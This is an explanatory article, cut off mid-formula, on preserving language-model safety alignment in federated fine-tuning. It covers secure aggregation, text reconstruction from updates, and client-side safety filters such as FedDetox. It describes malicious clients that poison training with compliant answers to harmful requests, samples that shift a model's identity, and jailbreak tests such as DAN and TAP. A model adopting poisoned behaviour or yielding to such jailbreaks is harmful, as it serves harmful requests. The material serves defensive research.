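# Keeping language models safe in federated training, when the server cannot see the data

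## Federated fine-tuning and the usual ways of making a language model safe

Federated learning trains one shared machine learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. These owners, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or firms. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and returns only the resulting change in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A central server combines these changes and sends out the improved model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, where the text people type is good training material for a language model but includes their passwords. Google and Apple later used the method for their phone keyboards.

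Researchers now also use federated training for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished language model on a smaller and more specific set of data. Developers of chat models usually give them safety alignment before release, which is training to refuse harmful requests while staying helpful. Some alignment methods require someone to read the training data, which no central party can do in a federation. Other methods don't require this, but training by the clients can weaken their effect.

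### One round of training

Federated training runs in rounds, and Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, divide a typical round into five steps:

1. The server selects some of the available clients. A phone might qualify only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The selected clients download the current model.
3. Each client trains the model on its local data.
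4. The server collects the clients' updates, meaning the changes in weights that local training produced, and combines them.
5. The server applies the combined update to the shared model, and the next round starts from there.

In the fourth step, a federation can also add secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates, or differential privacy, which uses clipping and noise to limit how much one client's data can change the result.

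The standard combining rule is federated averaging, or FedAvg. If client k has nₖ training examples and ends the round with weights wₖ, and n is the number of examples that all participating clients hold together, the new shared weights are

w_new = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

Since every client started from the same weights, this amounts to adding the weighted mean of the updates to the old model. For example, suppose one client has 300 examples and returns an update of +2 for a single model weight, while another has 100 examples and returns −2. The server computes (300/400) × 2 + (100/400) × (−2) = 1.5 − 0.5, so the weight rises by 1. An unweighted mean would have left it unchanged. A client with more data therefore has more influence, whatever the data contain, and updates in opposite directions partly cancel out.

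McMahan and colleagues averaged the weights of pairs of small networks that had been trained separately to recognise handwritten digits. The average was a bad model when the two networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights and then trained on different data, it had a lower error on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg relies on this, which is why each round begins with every client downloading the same model.

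### Adapters, phones and institutions

Language models have billions of weights, and sending all of them back and forth every round is expensive. Most federated fine-tuning therefore uses LoRA, a method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised for ordinary fine-tuning. The original weight matrix W₀ stays fixed, and training adjusts only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

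W = W₀ + B·A

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, with the rank r far smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing at first. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, an adapter of rank 16 has 262,144 trainable numbers, compared with about 67 million in the full matrix. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file stored for each fine-tuned version from 350 GB to 35 MB.

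In the federated version described in *Toward Responsible Federated Large Language Models* (Noh, 2025), the server distributes the large model once. After that, it sends only the shared adapter. Each client trains the adapter on its private conversations and sends it back, and the server combines the returned adapters.

Averaging the A matrices and the B matrices separately does not give the average of their products. Suppose two clients have equal amounts of data and each matrix is a single number. If one client returns B = 2 and A = 1 and the other returns B = 0 and A = 3, the products are 2 and 0, with a mean of 1, but the mean B times the mean A is 1 × 2 = 2. In FFA-LoRA, one of the federated methods that *FLoRIST* (2025) describes, clients keep A at its starting value and train only B. This removes the discrepancy if all clients share the same A, but it halves the number of trainable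 weights.

Federations also differ greatly in who takes part. Cross-device federations consist of phones or similar devices. Avent and colleagues give a typical population of a million to ten billion devices, with 50 to 5,000 training in each round. They expect at least 5% of the devices in a round to drop out before it ends, and most devices to take part only once in a given training task. Cross-silo federations consist of organisations such as hospitals or banks, usually "within a hundred" of them according to *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022). These clients are individually identifiable, are almost always available and can take part in every round. They also tend to hold more data each, and according to *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) they face looser limits on computing and communication.

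The difference matters for safety because a server can compare a hospital's update with the same hospital's earlier ones, and a consortium can bind its members by contract. Neither is practical with a phone that appears only once. Most experiments on the safety of federated language models have about as many clients as the smaller kind of federation, even when they are motivated by individual users. Noh simulates 20 clients. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) uses 10 in its main experiments and at most 100.

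### Safety methods for data in one place

**Filtering the training set.** A developer who holds all the data can use a safety filter to remove unsafe examples before training. The filter is a classifier that reads a request together with its answer and labels the pair safe or unsafe. Llama Guard 3, which is built on a Llama language model, is one such filter. A central party that does the filtering needs access to every example. OpenAI has screened the data that customers upload to fine-tune its models, and Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that such screening means inspecting customers' data, which raises privacy and intellectual property concerns. In federated training, the server cannot see the data, so the filter has to run on the client.

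In **supervised safety tuning**, the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with the refusals it should give. Training minimises the average of −log π(y | x), which raises the probability π(y | x) that the model assigns to each target answer y given its request x. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a set of roughly 10,000 examples by taking harmful prompts from a public collection and having GPT-4o write the refusals. The developer needs a safety dataset but no access to anyone's private data. The developer can also mix safety examples into a later fine-tuning set, which requires permission to add to that set but not to read it. When Qi and colleagues tried mixing on GPT-3.5 Turbo with harmless fine-tuning data, the share of test requests that drew the most harmful grade of answer fell from 31.8% to 19.7% at best, which was still higher than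 before fine-tuning.

**Preference training.** Demonstrations give the model one good answer; preference data tell it which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a reward model, a second network that predicts their choices by giving each answer a score. The language model then trains to produce answers with high scores, usually under a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model. For a request x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, it minimises

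−log σ( β · log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − β · log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) )

where π₀ is the model before this training, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how closely the model stays to π₀. The loss falls as the model shifts probability towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. Model providers typically apply RLHF or DPO before release, according to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026). Both need requests, pairs of answers and the judgements on them. A provider can write or buy these without seeing the data for any later fine-tuning, but if the preferences are to come from real users' conversations, the ordinary form of either method needs to read those conversations.

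**Constitutional AI** replaces much of the human judgement with a written list of principles. In Noh's version, the model answers a prompt designed to draw out a harmful response, then criticises and revises its answer. The developer tunes the model on the revised answers and then applies DPO, with the revision as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. This requires a set of such prompts, the principles and a model able to criticise itself, so a server can do it without reading any client data.

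### How client training can undo safety alignment

Three of these four methods can therefore run on a server that has no access to client data. However, what happens in the rounds before and after can cause harm in three ways.

An unaware client is honest but has not noticed harmful material in its data. Noh points out that records of real conversations are mostly uncurated and may include hate speech or harassment. Even an ordinary question such as whom to vote for can draw a one-sided answer, which then becomes a training example. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) reports that as few as 10 to 100 harmful examples can badly degrade an aligned model when one party fine-tunes it alone. In a federation, averaging dilutes each client's contribution, so the effect depends on how many clients have such material and how much of it they hold.

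A malicious client tries to do damage, either by training on harmful data or by altering its update directly. Ye and colleagues study clients that train on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, aiming for a model that behaves normally until someone makes a harmful request. They argue that such clients are hard to spot because, like other clients, they train the model to answer questions directly and in detail. In the experiments in *Safe-FedLLM* (2026), a 20% share of malicious clients was enough to degrade the shared model's safety significantly.

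The remaining way to weaken a model's safety involves no harmful data. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on common, harmless instruction datasets weakened the refusals of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They suggested that the model may forget its alignment, or that training for helpfulness conflicts with it. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports the same effect after training on school mathematics, sentiment classification and code. Guo and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 ordinary examples, and the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. With a LoRA adapter, the share fell to 2.4% after 100 examples but reached 44.8% after 5,000.

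The full fine-tuning result probably overstates the danger to a typical federation, because that run damaged the model more generally, lowering its score on a test of general knowledge by about 14 points, and because federations mostly train adapters. The adapter results are more relevant, and they vary by model. With the same 5,000 examples, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose only from 7.3% to 9.1%. Guo and colleagues explain the loss of safety by arguing that the fine-tuned model still represents a request as harmful internally, but its last layers no longer turn that into a refusal. Consistent with this, ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate back to zero after training on 100 harmless examples.

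This is the most difficult of the three for a federation, because the shared model can become less safe even when every client follows the rules and uses clean data. A safety filter then has nothing to remove, and there is no client to exclude.

### Measuring safety and helpfulness

Most safety tests give the model a fixed list of harmful requests and count how it responds. AdvBench, which both Noh and Ye and colleagues use, has 520 requests. The safety rate is the percentage of requests that the model handles safely, and it is commonly measured in one of two ways. For a rule-based rate, which Ye and colleagues label "Rule", researchers check each answer for set phrases, such as those typical of a refusal. For a model-based rate, another language model judges each request and answer; MD-Judge is a classifier made for this purpose.

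Many papers instead report the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of harmful requests that the model answers unsafely. For the same requests and the same judge, it equals 100 minus the safety rate. The name can be misleading because researchers also use it when nobody has attacked the model, as Guo and colleagues do for harmless fine-tuning. They measure it on a different list of requests, HEx-PHI, with another language model as judge.

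A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on all of these tests, so researchers usually test helpfulness too. MT-Bench does this with 80 questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding. Each question has a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10. Ye and colleagues score only the first answer to each question.

Rule-based and model-based safety rates can differ widely on the same model. In one of Ye and colleagues' runs with no malicious clients, the shared model had a safety rate of 79.04% by the phrase rule and 43.27% by MD-Judge. On 520 requests, that is 411 safe answers against 225, so MD-Judge marked as unsafe at least 186 answers that passed the rule. An answer that apologises and then complies could be scored this way. The rule can also give the lower rate. One model that the server had retrained on safety data scored 62.69% by the rule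 and 72.88% by MD-Judge, perhaps because it declined in words that the rule did not list. Classifiers make mistakes too, so neither number is the true rate, and comparing two defences means little unless both are scored by the same measure.

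## What the server can and cannot see

A federation can hide client data from its server in four senses, and the safety methods the server can use depend on which one applies.

- **(a) Individual updates.** The server receives each client's update and knows who sent it, but never receives the data. Plain federated averaging works this way.
- **(b) Sum only.** The clients use secure aggregation, so the server learns the sum of a round's updates and no single one.
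- **(c) Noisy sum.** The clients also apply differential privacy, so the sum already contains noise when the server gets it.
- **(d) Attested enclave.** Protected hardware proves to the clients which program it is running, and they send it their data or updates in encrypted form. The program can read them, but the operator of the machine sees only what the program releases.

Secure aggregation alone does not add noise to the sum. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) lists several such protocols that leave the published total without differential privacy. If the server adds the noise, outsiders get a noisy model, but the server has already seen the exact figures. If each client adds enough noise to protect itself, the total noise is excessive, according to *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024).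 Clients can instead each add a small share of the noise and combine the results by secure aggregation, but Eichner and colleagues report that this still gives a worse trade-off between privacy and accuracy than a trusted server would.

With an enclave, the data may leave the client. Eichner and colleagues at Google describe a system in which devices upload encrypted messages, each tagged with the complete set of computations allowed to use it. Because the enclave can train on uploaded data directly, a federation could train models too large to send to phones. Clients check the program before they send anything, and *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) also relies on this step.

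These four senses describe only the server's view. A client can subtract one round's shared model from the next to get the combined update, so it can see about as much as a server that receives only the sum.

### Secure aggregation with three clients

Bonawitz and colleagues introduced the standard protocol in 2017. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number called a mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. The masks hide the individual updates and cancel out in the sum. *LightSecAgg* (So, He and colleagues, 2021) explains the protocol with a three-client example.

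Take a model with a single weight and three clients whose updates are 5, 2 and 9. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 4, clients 1 and 3 share −3, and clients 2 and 3 share 6. The lower-numbered client in each pair adds the mask, so the messages are:

- Client 1: 5 + 4 + (−3) = 6
- Client 2: 2 − 4 + 6 = 4
- Client 3: 9 − (−3) − 6 = 6

The server adds the clients' messages, 6, 4 and 6, and gets 16, which is also the sum of their updates, 5, 2 and 9. Clients 1 and 3 sent the same message although their updates were different.

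With masks this small, the server could still learn something about an update from its message. Real protocols convert updates to whole numbers and do the arithmetic modulo some large number, so a total that passes the limit wraps round to zero. The protocol in *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) uses 2³² as the limit. If each mask is equally likely to be any number in that range, so is each message, whatever the update was.

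**Dropouts.** Suppose client 1 loses its connection after agreeing on masks but before sending its message. The server receives 4 + 6 = 10, but the two remaining updates add up to 11, because client 1's masks no longer cancel. To allow for this, each client splits the key to its masks into shares and gives them to the others beforehand. Any two of the three shares can rebuild the key, so the server collects shares from clients 2 and 3, works out the masks 4 and −3, and adds them back: 10 + 4 − 3 = 11.

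This creates a problem if client 1 was only slow. Its message, 6, might arrive after the server has worked out client 1's masks, and the server could then compute the private update, 6 − 4 + 3 = 5. In the full protocol, each client therefore also adds a private mask that no other client knows, and distributes shares of that mask too. The other clients help the server remove a client's private mask if that client finished the round, or its pairwise masks if it dropped out, but never both.

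**Collusion.** If N clients take part, D of them drop out and T secretly cooperate with the server, the protocol protects the rest as long as N − D > T. Three clients can therefore tolerate one dropout and one colluder, since 3 − 1 > 1. This guarantee from So and colleagues assumes that everyone follows the protocol, even if some try to learn other clients' data.

No protocol for computing an exact sum can prevent subtraction, however. If clients 2 and 3 share their updates with the server, it can compute the remaining client's update as 16 − 2 − 9 = 5. The server may not need other clients to cooperate. Eichner and colleagues describe an operator that fills a round with simulated clients whose contributions are all zero, so that the sum equals the one real client's update. They call this a major challenge for secure aggregation. A phone has no obvious way to verify that the thousand other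 phones in its round exist, whereas hospitals in a consortium can at least check who the other members are.

### Text that leaks from updates and models

Training computes an update from the model's internal representations of the text, so the update can contain enough information to reconstruct that text. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) tested this for a server that follows the rules but examines what it receives. The researchers computed gradients, the raw changes to the weights computed in a single training step, on Gemma-3-4B, an open language model with about four billion weights. The private data were Wikipedia passages of 16 tokens (words or parts of words). ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap between the recovered and original tokens on a scale up to 100, was 98.8 when the gradient came from one passage and 92.2 when it came from eight.

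Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each number in the gradient lowered these scores to 71.1 and 19.4. Kalikman and colleagues chose noise levels that would still let the model learn well, without aiming for a particular privacy guarantee. The results therefore do not show that differential privacy fails, but they show that a little noise is not enough to protect a client who trains on one short text.

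The passages were short, and the gradients were for the model's own weights rather than for LoRA adapters. Adapters reveal less to a server that follows the rules. According to *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026), DAGER, the strongest earlier method, works on LoRA only if the batch has no more tokens than the adapter's rank. That rank is typically between 1 and 64, and a single email can have more tokens than that.

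A dishonest server can get around this limit by altering the model it sends out. Sami and colleagues showed this with simulated clients that were training BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, to classify text. In most cases, they recovered 16-token texts almost completely. When a client trained on 64 texts at once, they still recovered between 42% and 52% of the tokens. Their method is not designed to keep the model accurate, so a client that tested the model might become suspicious, but the server needs only one round.

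Hiding the individual updates helps, but it does not always protect the training data. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) studied a curious client that sees only the change in the shared model. Four other clients each trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, on 32 short film reviews. The researchers recovered 100 of the 128 sentences exactly from the combined update, with no false ones. Limiting the size of the gradients did not reduce this number, and changing the number of local steps had no effect. Every level of noise they tried brought exact recovery to zero. Kalikman and colleagues' partial recovery under noise is consistent with this result, because a reconstruction can share many words with a sentence without matching it exactly.

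A sum protects sentences better when it covers more of them. In a separate test with shorter sentences, Shrikanth and colleagues recovered 41% to 43% when the sum covered 512 sentences, and recovery approached zero for much larger sums. The method also made more errors on longer texts. With emails of up to 96 tokens, only two-thirds of the sentences it accepted were correct. The attack works fully on only one family of model designs, and it uses changes to the tables that link words to numbers, which LoRA normally leaves fixed. It therefore matters most for a few institutions that fine-tune a whole model on small batches, and much less for thousands of phones that train an adapter.

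Text can also leak from the finished model, whatever the server saw during training. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?*, had four clients fine-tune Llama models on emails from Enron for 60 rounds, using each email only once. They then gave the shared model the first 80% of an email and let it write the rest. In the last ten rounds, 1.0% of completions from the smallest model (one billion weights) and 2.0% from the largest (13 billion) were nearly identical to the original.

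Small percentages can still include sensitive details. Guo, Liu and colleagues checked the 8-billion-weight model's completions by hand for names, dates, phone numbers, email addresses and web links, and found that it had reproduced 44 of 118 (37%) correctly. They checked only the 30% of samples with the best reconstructions, so this is not the rate for the whole dataset. LoRA and differential privacy both reduced leakage, but the models also learned less from the data. A safety-aligned version of Llama still leaked data, but less than the ordinary version.

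Regulators have drawn similar conclusions. In *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor warn against assuming that the exchanged data or the resulting models are anonymous. The UK's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, in *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), advises organisations to assess the risk of someone observing a single client's update and to combine federated learning with other privacy techniques if they find any such risk.

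A server that receives individual clients' updates has almost the same access as if it could see their data, at least when batches are small or the server departs from the training protocol. Keeping files on clients' own machines therefore gives them only weak protection from the server.

### The dilemma between inspection and privacy

The obvious remedy is to hide the updates, but a server may also need them to find clients that are making the model unsafe. The dilemma has three premises:

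1. Excluding a harmful client requires telling it apart from the others.
2. Telling clients apart requires information about each of them.
3. Information about each client can leak its data.

If all three hold, the server cannot exclude harmful clients without learning something about individual clients, which puts the privacy of honest ones at risk.

In the three-client example, the server sees only that the updates add up to 16. They could be 5, 2 and 9, or they could be 1, 1 and 14, in which case client 3 might deserve a closer look. Taking the median instead of the mean would limit that client's effect, but the median is 5 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the server can't calculate it from the sum. *CQSA* (2026) lists other robust aggregation methods that also need separate, unencrypted updates, including Krum, which selects the updates closest to the majority, and FLTrust, which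 compares each update with a trusted one.

A plain sum also gives a malicious client a lot of power over the total. If the other two updates add up to 7, client 3 can make the total −100 by sending −107. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) describes how one such participant can stop a model from converging, and treats as an open question whether robust rules can work with existing secure aggregation.

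The server can make a model safer without excluding any client. After aggregation, it can apply safety training to the combined model using its own data, and it doesn't need to know which client caused the damage. This could also help when harmless fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals. However, a malicious client stays in the federation and can undo the repair in the next round. The server also has to notice the damage, and *SAFELearning* (2021) raises the concern that the server may lack suitable data for testing the model.

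A client can run a safety filter on its own data, so the second premise doesn't require the server to hold the information. This suits an unaware client, which has no reason to cheat, but a malicious client can skip the filter and claim to have used it. Cryptographic proofs can partly address this problem by letting a client show that its update satisfies a rule without revealing the update. RiseFL, one of the systems covered in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), uses such proofs to check limits on each update. But each proof covers only its own rule, and an update can be small enough to pass and still train the model to answer harmful requests.

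The server could also run a robust rule on encrypted updates, although the comparisons these rules need take a lot of computation on encrypted data. Or it could examine groups of clients, an idea that FedGT borrows from group testing. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) cites FedGT as an attempt to identify malicious clients under secure aggregation.

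Suppose a server can see the sum of the updates from each of four pairs of clients: A and B, C and D, A and C, and B and D. If the model behaves badly only when the server adds a sum that includes A's update, A is the likely cause. The server can't work out any individual update from these four sums, but it learns more than the overall total, such as the difference between B's update and C's. If it also saw the sum for A and D, it could calculate all four updates. Each additional sum helps the server find the harmful client but also reveals more about the other clients' updates.

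The third premise, that the information has to leak data, is well supported for full updates, as the reconstruction experiments show. It is much weaker for a single pass-or-fail result, which can carry only one bit, although repeated tests can reveal more. It also matters who receives the information. In an attested enclave, a program can compare full updates, reject some and release only the combined model, so the operator doesn't see the individual updates. The clients then have to trust the hardware. Eichner and colleagues exclude physical attacks from the scope of their design, as well as side channels, where an observer infers secrets from signals such as timing or memory access. The released model can still leak text unless the program also applies differential privacy.

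The dilemma is therefore strict only when one party must read full updates to exclude clients. Checks by the clients, proofs, enclaves and repair after aggregation each avoid part of it, but they require trusting somebody or something else, or they leave the harmful client in place. The benefits of defences also do not necessarily add up when they are combined. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) examines a client that manipulates its own updates to reconstruct other clients' data. The attack worked even with differential privacy or robust aggregation in place, and some badly configured defences made the leakage worse than with no protection.

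The table shows which methods can run in each arrangement, regardless of how well they work.

| Safety method | (a) Individual updates | (b) Sum only | (c) Noisy sum | (d) Attested enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients filter their own data | Yes, on trust | Yes, on trust | Yes, on trust | Yes; the enclave can also filter uploaded data |
| Comparing updates to exclude clients or limit outliers | Yes | Only with group sums or costly encrypted computation | As with (b), but noise hides small differences | Yes, inside the enclave |
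| Limiting the size of each update | Yes, by the server | By the clients, on trust or with proofs | By the clients, on trust or with proofs | Yes, by the enclave |
| Proofs that an update obeys a rule | Yes, but the server can check many rules directly | Yes | Yes, if the proof also covers the noise | Yes, but the enclave can check many rules directly |
| Safety training and testing of the combined model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, inside the enclave or after release |
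| Central filtering of training examples | No | No | No | Only by the enclave's program, if clients upload data |

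## Filtering harmful data on the client's device

Since only the client can read its own data, the usual design runs the safety filter on the client. The server trains the filter, a classifier, on its own examples and sends it to clients with the model. Before local training, each client deletes or replaces any samples the filter marks as unsafe. The server doesn't learn which samples those were. The filter is compatible with secure aggregation and differential privacy because it runs before the client computes an update.

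The design depends on three assumptions:

- **The client runs the filter.** A malicious client can skip it, unless the federation demands proof.
- **The device can carry it.** The best-known filters are language models with billions of weights, sometimes larger than the model that the clients are training.
- **The filter works on data its makers never saw.** The server can measure the filter's errors on its own examples, but not on the clients' data.

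### A large filter with 20 simulated clients

Noh tested this design with Llama Guard 3, which has eight billion weights. The client data came from SQuARe, a public collection of sensitive questions whose answers are labelled acceptable or harmful. Each of the 20 clients held 1,000 samples, about 30% of them harmful.

A filter's recall is the share of harmful samples that it catches, and its precision is the share of flagged samples that are harmful. As released, Llama Guard 3 had a precision of 90.6% but a recall of only 0.5%, so it caught about 30 of the 6,000 harmful samples in the federation. Recall was probably this low because the definitions of harm differ. SQuARe's standard for an acceptable answer is strict and rules out, for example, some predictions about the future, while Llama Guard 3 follows a general list of hazards.

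Noh then fine-tuned the filter on the server with 10,000 harmful and 10,000 acceptable answers from the same collection. Recall rose to 73.7%, and precision fell to 56.7%. For a client with 1,000 samples, 300 of them harmful, this means:

- The filter catches 0.737 × 300 ≈ 221 harmful samples and misses about 79.
- Those 221 are 56.7% of everything it flags, so it flags 221 / 0.567 ≈ 390 samples. About 169 of these are acceptable.
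- The client trains on the remaining 610 samples, of which about 79, or 13%, are harmful.

The filter therefore more than halved the share of harmful data, but it also discarded 169 of the 700 acceptable samples, nearly a quarter. Its accuracy was 75.5%, compared with 70% for a filter that flagged nothing on the same data.

Even this imperfect filter made the shared model safer. Under FedAvg, the rule-based safety rate on AdvBench fell from 99.6% before federated training to 72.5% after training on unfiltered data. With the filter, it fell to 81.2%, so the filter prevented about a third of the loss. With SCAFFOLD, a training method that corrects for differences between clients' data, the filter raised the rate from 72.7% to 78.8%. Constitutional AI on the server had a much larger effect in the same experiments.

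The filter did not restore helpfulness. The model's MT-Bench score fell from 6.8 to 2.7 after FedAvg training without the filter, and to 2.4 with it. Most of this loss must come from something other than the samples the filter removed, perhaps the narrow style of the dataset.

These results probably overstate what a real server could achieve, because Noh's filter was trained on 20,000 labelled examples of the same kind as the clients' data. A server that cannot see private conversations would rarely have such a set. Without one, recall can be as low as 0.5%, although a filter whose definition of harm is closer to the federation's would do better.

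Other tests also show that filters perform very differently on different kinds of data. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the filter that was most accurate on published prompts scored 91.0% on them but 33.8% on newly written attack prompts. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compares filters by F1, which combines precision and recall into one score of at most 1. On material about Instagram, the filters averaged 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Most of them had much higher precision than recall, so they were more likely to miss harmful text than to flag safe text. Noh's fine-tuned filter did the opposite, so a server can't assume which kind of error its clients' filters will make more often.

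Size is a separate obstacle, because Llama Guard 3 takes up about 16 GB at two bytes per weight. Noh's copy needed about a minute to process 1,000 samples on an A100, a data-centre chip. A hospital could run the model, but few phones have enough memory.

### FedDetox: a filter small enough for a phone

In *FedDetox*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) shrank the filter by distillation, which trains a small "student" model to reproduce the judgements of a large "teacher". The student, MobileBERT, is a language model with 25 million weights. It is about 320 times smaller than the teacher, Llama Guard 3, and 60 times smaller than the model the clients were training.

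The server does the distillation before federated training starts, on more than 14,000 samples. About 60% of them are harmless, and the rest come mainly from two public collections of harmful requests. The student minimises

α · T² · KL(student ‖ teacher) + (1 − α) · CE(true label, student)

The first term measures the distance between the student's and the teacher's probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe". Dividing both models' raw scores by the temperature T makes these probabilities less extreme, so the student also learns which requests the teacher found borderline. The second term is the standard penalty for giving the correct label a low probability, and α balances the two terms. The teacher, Llama Guard 3, missed some of the harmful samples, so Zhu and colleagues labelled these unsafe themselves to help the student learn to detect them.

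Each client then applies the student to its own requests. If the estimated probability that a request is unsafe exceeds a threshold, the client keeps the request and builds a DPO preference pair from it, with a standard refusal as the preferred answer and the original harmful answer as the rejected one.

The experiments trained rank-8 LoRA adapters on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Ten simulated clients held about 16,000 prompts between them, 40% of them harmful. Zhu and colleagues made some of the harmful samples by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a public preference dataset. In each of 100 rounds, two clients trained with DPO and the server combined their adapters using FedAvg.

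The first table shows the safety results. The DAN test consists of 1,405 fixed prompts that use role-play or long instructions to get around refusals. In the TAP test, an automated attacker repeatedly revises 100 harmful requests. XSTest checks whether the model answers unsafe prompts and whether it refuses safe ones.

| Model | AdvBench ASR | DAN ASR | TAP ASR | Unsafe XSTest prompts answered | Safe XSTest prompts answered |
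|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 10.8% | 83.56% | 67.0% | 24.0% | 92.8% |
| Mixed data, no filter | 30.8% | 78.51% | 77.0% | 44.0% | 97.2% |
| Mixed data, FedDetox | 14.0% | 74.80% | 61.0% | 25.0% | 94.4% |

The second table covers truthfulness (TruthfulQA), general knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K), and includes a run on harmless data only.

| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
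|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.9% | 59.6% | 60.7% |
| Harmless data only | 45.8% | 60.0% | 56.8% |
| Mixed data, no filter | 33.9% | 57.9% | 53.5% |
| Mixed data, FedDetox | 38.9% | 59.1% | 55.4% |

On AdvBench and XSTest, FedDetox restored most of the model's original safety. The DAN results are harder to interpret, because the original model did worst and training on harmful data appeared to help. On TAP, FedDetox beat the original model by six requests out of 100, a difference too small to conclude much from.

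Zhu and colleagues describe the loss in the model's other abilities as minimal. That is fair for MMLU and GSM8K, but FedDetox recovered only 5.0 of the 11.9 points that the model had lost on TruthfulQA because of the harmful data. They suggest that harmful samples often contain false claims, and a filter for unsafe requests wouldn't necessarily catch those.

FedDetox also reduced unsafe answers from a version of the model without any safety training. That version answered 62.8% of AdvBench requests unsafely at the start, 58.7% after training on the mixed data and 15.8% after training with FedDetox.

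The paper gives no recall or precision for its MobileBERT filter, so the final model's safety is the only evidence of how well the filter worked. The claim that the filter adds negligible work on a phone is based on the filter's small size. It is plausible but untested, because all the experiments ran on data-centre chips.

### Deleting or replacing

Zhu and colleagues also tried deleting the flagged samples instead of replacing them. Training without a filter had raised the attack success rate on AdvBench from 10.8% to 30.8%. With deletion the rate was 25.6%, and with replacement it was 14.0%. They argue that deletion leaves the model without examples of harmful requests paired with the answers it should give.

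This explanation is reasonable, but the comparison does not isolate it, because replacement both removes harmful training examples and adds thousands of safety examples. The added examples might account for most of the benefit, since as few as ten restored refusals after harmless fine-tuning in Guo and colleagues' experiments. Adding them does not require a filter, because a server could send clients a standard set of refusals to train on. A fairer test would therefore be to delete the flagged samples and add an equal number of standard refusals.

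The filter's mistakes also do more harm when flagged examples are replaced rather than deleted. MobileBERT reads only the request, whereas Noh's filter also reads the answer. Suppose a hospital's records include a nurse's question about the lethal dose of a drug, with a correct answer. If the filter flags it, deletion loses one useful example, but replacement trains the model to refuse the question and to treat the correct answer as the wrong one. The model refused only 5.6% of XSTest's safe prompts with FedDetox, compared with 7.2% before training, which is reassuring. However, XSTest contains general questions, and a federation of hospitals would need a test with medical ones.

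Replacing a flagged sample is also worse for privacy than deleting it, because a deleted sample has no influence on the client's update. The DPO loss depends on the rejected answer, so replacement keeps the flagged text in the update, and a server might recover it from there. That text may be among the most sensitive that a client holds, such as an angry email or a message about abuse.

### Samples that look harmless

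A filter that judges content cannot catch samples whose content is harmless, even though fine-tuning on them can weaken refusals. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested filtering outside a federation, by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 dialogue summaries plus 100 harmful samples. When the harmful samples were openly harmful, filtering with Llama Guard cut the attack success rate from 98% to 7%. When they contained nothing openly harmful but gave the model a new identity, Llama Guard cut the rate only from 75% to 53%.

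Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, found that choosing training data with a content filter can leave a model less safe than choosing it at random. They used Llama Guard 3 to rank the samples in Dolly, a common instruction dataset, and fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct on the 1,000 it rated safest. On a set of direct harmful requests, the attack success rate was 66.75%, compared with 37.00% after training on random samples. With another dataset, Alpaca, the filter did better than random selection: the rate was 18.75%, compared with 36.75%.

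Several groups have therefore tried to predict what a sample will do to the model instead of judging what it contains. GradShield starts from a simple measure of the model's readiness to refuse. Given a harmful request, it takes the model's score for "I" as the first word of the answer, as in "I can't", and subtracts its score for "Sure". Call the difference S. The risk score of a training sample x is then

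risk(x) = ∇L(x) · ∇S

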